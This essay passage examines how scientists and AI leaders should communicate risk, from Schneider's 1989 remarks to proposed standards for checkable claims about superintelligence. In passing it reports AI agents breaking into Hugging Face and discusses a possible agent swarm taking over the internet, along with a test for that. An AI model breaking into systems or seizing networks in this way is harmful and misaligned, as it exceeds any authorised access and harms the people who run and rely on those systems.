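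Schneider said much the same to a magazine in 1989. To get media coverage, he said, scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts". Each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both." Critics quoted the interview for years, usually without that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to him a sentence he had never said, that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied in the American Physical Society's newspaper that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration.

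Schneider was right about the false quotation, but the full passage is still open to criticism. Speaking of a balance suggests that a scientist may trade some honesty for effect, and hoping for both is no guide when she can't have both. It would be better to treat honesty as a limit. A scientist who is short of time has to leave things out, which is fine as long as the missing details wouldn't change what a reasonable listener concludes.

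Curry (2011), a climate scientist who often criticises her colleagues, argued that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they discuss their latest research with the media. She is partly right, because campaigners are tempted to simplify in favour of their cause, but anyone who talks to a reporter has to simplify.

Schneider's remedies are more useful than his account of the problem. One was to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He compared the weather to a throw of enormous dice, with about 120 faces for wet, dry, hot and cold months. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones, but nobody can tell from a single throw that the dice are loaded. By this test, Hawking's comparison of people to ants in the way of a dam is a poor metaphor, because the ants are certain to drown. Coxon's phrase "gambling with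 our lives" is better because it allows for a good outcome.

Schneider also recommended publishing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that people who hear the short version can look up the caveats. He wanted scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. When scientists give odds, they should say whether the figure comes from data or from their own judgement, as Hubinger did when he described his 10% estimate as personal.

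### Is honesty always owed?

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He bases his argument on climate science, where people often learn from institutions that report a consensus.

*Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) sets out John's reasoning before arguing against it. In his account, people learn from scientists in two steps. They first conclude that scientists are making a claim because it meets scientific standards, and then accept the claim because they accept those standards. The speaker's private opinion plays no part in this. A spokesperson can properly report a consensus she doubts, but a scientist shouldn't announce a sincere belief based on evidence that nobody has reviewed. This second point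 is a good one, and it applies to all sides of the debate about superintelligence, so sincerity doesn't justify either LeCun or Yudkowsky in publishing an unsupported claim.

John also thinks openness can backfire. Many people have a naive idea of how science works and may lose trust when they see researchers clinging to their theories, even though such stubbornness can be useful while evidence accumulates. To question whether scientists must always be honest, he imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep and can bring the villagers only by shouting that there is a pack. The shout is false, but it leads the villagers to believe correctly that the sheep are in danger. John accepts that honesty should be the default, but thinks a falsely precise claim may sometimes serve the public better than an honest account of the uncertainty.

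Figdor answers that the shepherd manipulates the villagers. John himself makes this objection to "wishful speaking", his term for making poorly established claims to achieve some practical end. Figdor also points out that scientists now compete with many other sources for the public's belief, and can earn it by being open. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, likewise rejects the idea that experts may lie to preserve public trust in them.

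A shepherd who sees one wolf might be excused for shouting that there is a pack, because the villagers would do much the same thing about either. Whoever is right about climate science, that excuse doesn't work for superintelligence, which nobody has seen and where the right response depends on the odds. A 1% chance of extinction might justify safety tests, while a 90% chance might justify a worldwide ban. A scientist who inflates the odds, or rounds 5% down to nothing, is therefore making the government's decision for it.

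John and Figdor agree that wishful speaking is wrong, and this rule alone would cover a good deal of hype. It applies both to an executive who announces the singularity to attract investors and to a campaigner who predicts certain death to get a law passed.

### Responsibility for how others use the words

It would be unfair to blame a scientist for every unintended use that editors, politicians and strangers make of her words. Schneider couldn't have stopped Simon from printing a false quotation. A scientist also isn't to blame if a minister understands her perfectly and then passes a bad law. But she is partly responsible for misunderstandings that she could have foreseen and easily prevented, and her share of the responsibility depends mainly on how much control she had.

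A scientist has the most control over press coverage of her work when she approves a press release, because she sees the text in advance, knows what her study didn't show and can refuse to approve it. The US Office of Research Integrity cites a 2002 analysis by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, who found that press releases often failed to emphasise a study's limitations. In some cases the researchers had been consulted. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health research behind them and the news stories that followed. When a release wrongly presented a correlation as a cause, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. Journalists do exaggerate on their own, but much of the exaggeration that scientists blame on them begins in a text that a scientist could have changed.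 Kevin Weil had even more control over his post about the Erdős problems, since he wrote it himself.

Leaving a false headline uncorrected can be almost as bad. ACM's code requires people who cause harm unintentionally to undo or mitigate it as far as possible, and also asks them to respond to misleading information about computing. How much a scientist owes depends on whether she knows about the headline, how badly it misleads and how easily she can correct it. Altman denied the rumour about AGI in January 2025 in a single post. "AI 2027" took seven months to clear up a confusion that its title had caused.

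This duty has limits, because Hinton could spend every day correcting headlines and never finish. One clear statement in a prominent place is usually enough. A scientist owes only a serious attempt at correction, because corrections often fail. Schneider, for example, explained the context of his 1989 remarks to Simon during a television debate in November 1995, months before Simon's article appeared.

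A number given in an interview is harder to control, because someone else decides what to print. But scientists can foresee that a percentage will be quoted without its caveat. On *Newsnight*, Hinton gave his caveat only after endorsing the 10%, which made it easy to quote the number alone. If he had begun with "Nobody can estimate this properly", the caveat would have been harder to leave out. He bears a small part of the blame, and the writers who omitted the caveat bear more.

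Signing a letter usually carries the least responsibility. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026). Most signatories add little to a letter that would have appeared without them, but Hinton and Bengio, who were named in the headline of Nichols's report, gave this one much of its reach. All signatories are responsible for what the text says, including words they wouldn't have chosen. In 2025, Stuart Russell signed a call for a "prohibition" and explained that it wasn't a ban in the usual sense. He was right to clarify, but asking for a different word would have been better.

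### Building what one calls deadly

People also judge a warning by how the speaker behaves, and some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that key staff who endorsed Coxon's warning were still working at Anthropic. Many listeners find this absurd. They reason that someone who believes an industry has a 10% chance of killing everyone should stop working in it, and that if he stays, he either doesn't believe it or doesn't care.

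People who stay mainly reply that they can make the technology safer from inside, and that someone worse would build it if they left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would be reckless. He says Anthropic has sought a middle way by showing that a careful company can succeed and so getting its rivals to compete on safety.

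In principle, a careful company can help build superintelligence and warn the public about it without hypocrisy, if taking part lowers the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without the company and 9% with it. If the company's presence speeds up the race, though, the chance with it may be 11%. Nobody can measure a difference this small, and people whose salaries depend on the answer will be inclined to believe that the company lowers the risk.

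In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would have to tell him to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility George has for his own actions, which he doesn't have for what another chemist would do.

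Even someone who thinks George should take the job can doubt that Anthropic is in his position. George would do less harm because he would work half-heartedly, but Anthropic is doing its best to succeed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company that lags behind can fairly say that others would get there without it, but this is harder for the leader to say because its rivals are trying to keep up with it.

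Bengio raised the same problem in October in a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that staff have good reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But each American company, he writes, claims that it alone will deploy the technology morally, and he rejects this argument, since at most one of them can be right. He thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

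Bengio also admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. This admission is credible evidence of how scientists fool themselves, and anyone who finds the case for staying convenient should take it seriously.

But if everyone who cared about safety took Bengio's advice and left, the least worried people would be training the most capable models. Bengio also has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, which he discloses, since he wants people to join efforts like LawZero, his own non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He also writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", a standard nobody could follow. Taken literally, it would rule out his own work on safe AI, which can't be entirely free of risk either.

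Joe Benton took a middle course. He had already left Anthropic's safety team when Coxon's thread appeared, and was about to join the outside evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. If he is right, good intentions inside any one company can't solve the problem, and researchers may do more good at organizations that don't sell models.

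Amodei wants to slow the whole industry down without leaving it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about the dangers of stronger ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments this year changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposes three steps:

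1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Suspicion is reasonable because a pact to slow down could protect whichever company is ahead. But Amodei's first step needs no exemption and lets outsiders report embarrassing facts about his own company, so it is harder to dismiss as self-serving.

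None of this shows whether superintelligence is dangerous. People who warn about a technology while building it can still be right, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cancer, but they owe the public more than other speakers do. They should explain how their own work may add to the risk as well as reduce it, and say in advance what would make them stop. ACM's code already includes a similar principle that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it.

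### What AI researchers think of the hype

Many AI researchers want their profession to act collectively against hype. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) describes a report on the future of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published in March 2025. The report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, includes a survey in which 79% of respondents disagreed that current perceptions of AI's capabilities match reality, and 90% said that the mismatch hinders research. Most of that 90% (74% of all respondents) thought that hype was driving the direction of research. In addition, 78% of respondents wanted the community to fact-check claims about AI.

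These numbers are less reliable than they look. Only 36% of the people who took the survey chose to answer the questions on this subject, and those annoyed by hype had the most reason to, a bias the chapter acknowledges. The 90% figure comes from a question about how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was. And a researcher who thought the public *underrated* AI would also have disagreed that perceptions match reality, so the answers don't establish the chapter's conclusion that respondents found the perception overblown, though most of them probably did.

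Most forecasters, including AI researchers, underestimated AI's progress over the following eighteen months, so fact-checkers who shared the respondents' views in early 2025 might have marked some accurate forecasts as wrong. A useful fact-checking body would need members who expect superintelligence soon as well as critics such as Brooks and Gary Marcus, who both sat on the society's follow-up panel.

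The report also says that 59% wanted a repository of AI predictions that the community would check regularly, but its breakdown of 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed adds up to 69%. If 59% is correct, this was the least popular of the five proposals, while educating the public was the most popular, with 87%. That would be a pity, because a repository would record everyone's failed predictions without anyone having to decide beforehand who was exaggerating.

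### Standards for a responsible claim

Scientists can make checkable claims without waiting for a repository. The codes and the arguments above suggest five standards for anyone who speaks publicly about superintelligence.

1. **Define the event.** "AGI", "takeover" and "the singularity" mean different things to different people. A good definition lets two people who disagree about the future agree later on whether the event happened.
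2. **Give a date and a probability.** A range is fine, and so is "I don't know, but I can't rule it out". An invented number is worse than none.
3. **Separate findings from judgement.** Listeners should be able to tell what someone has measured from what the speaker thinks will follow.
4. **Disclose interests.** These include shares, jobs and research funding, as well as a book or a rival technology to promote.
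5. **Correct mistakes in public.** The correction should appear where the original claim did, and be as easy to find.

Boosters often fail the first two. In the same essay that calls for a slowdown, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He gives a timeframe, but "could" might mean anything from a 5% to a 95% chance, and he doesn't say which diseases are major or whether a disease counts as cured if a treatment exists but few people can get it.

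Sceptics have to meet the same standards. Williams, who calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism", says a responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, deny that AI can do things it already does or is clearly on track to do, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. She also doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. She can start from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, because crazy things rarely happen. But since none of her arguments is decisive, she has to admit that believers in superintelligence may be right, and Williams thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

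These are good rules, and following them would have saved several critics from embarrassment. But one is hard to apply because people disagree about what AI is "clearly on track" to do. A sceptic could also follow all of them while predicting only that progress will be slower and more uneven than believers expect, which almost any outcome would seem to confirm. A sceptic who wants credit for being right should also say how much slower, and by when.

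### Two claims rewritten

In his September essay, Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He gives a date and makes clear that this is his own worry, which is better than most alarming claims. But he doesn't say how likely it is, and it would be hard to establish that a swarm had the ability unless it used it. With invented numbers, since he gave none, a version that meets the standards might read:

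> I think there is a 20% chance that by September 2027 a group of AI agents will be able to seize half the computers on a sealed test network of 10,000 and hold them for a week while security specialists try to remove the agents. The break-in at Hugging Face is a fact, but my claim that such agents could also take over much of the internet is a judgement. I run a company that sells AI and may benefit from the rules I am proposing. If evaluators run this test and the agents fail, I will say so here.

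This version is less frightening than the original, but evaluators could test it, and readers would know by autumn 2027 whether to trust his next warning.

LeCun's statement that he has "zero concerns" about extinction needs more work, because it has no date and describes his feelings instead of the danger. Again with invented numbers, he could say:

> I put the chance that AI kills more than nine in ten people by the end of 2036 below 1 in 1,000. Today's AI is much better at mathematics than at dealing with the physical world. In my judgement, language models will never close this gap, but many of my colleagues disagree. I would raise my estimate if a robot controlled by a language model could do repairs in houses it had never seen. I run a company developing a different kind of AI. If I change my mind, I will say so publicly.

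Nobody can test a forecast of 1 in 1,000 by waiting to see what happens, because even if the true chance were 1 in 10, humanity would probably survive. The sentence about repairs is therefore the most useful part, because listeners learn from it what evidence would change his mind.

Both versions are too long for Schneider's twenty-second television spot, but the most important part takes about five seconds to say: "One chance in five by next autumn, in my judgement, and I could be wrong." The definition, the reasons and the speaker's interests can go in an article for anyone who wants to check.
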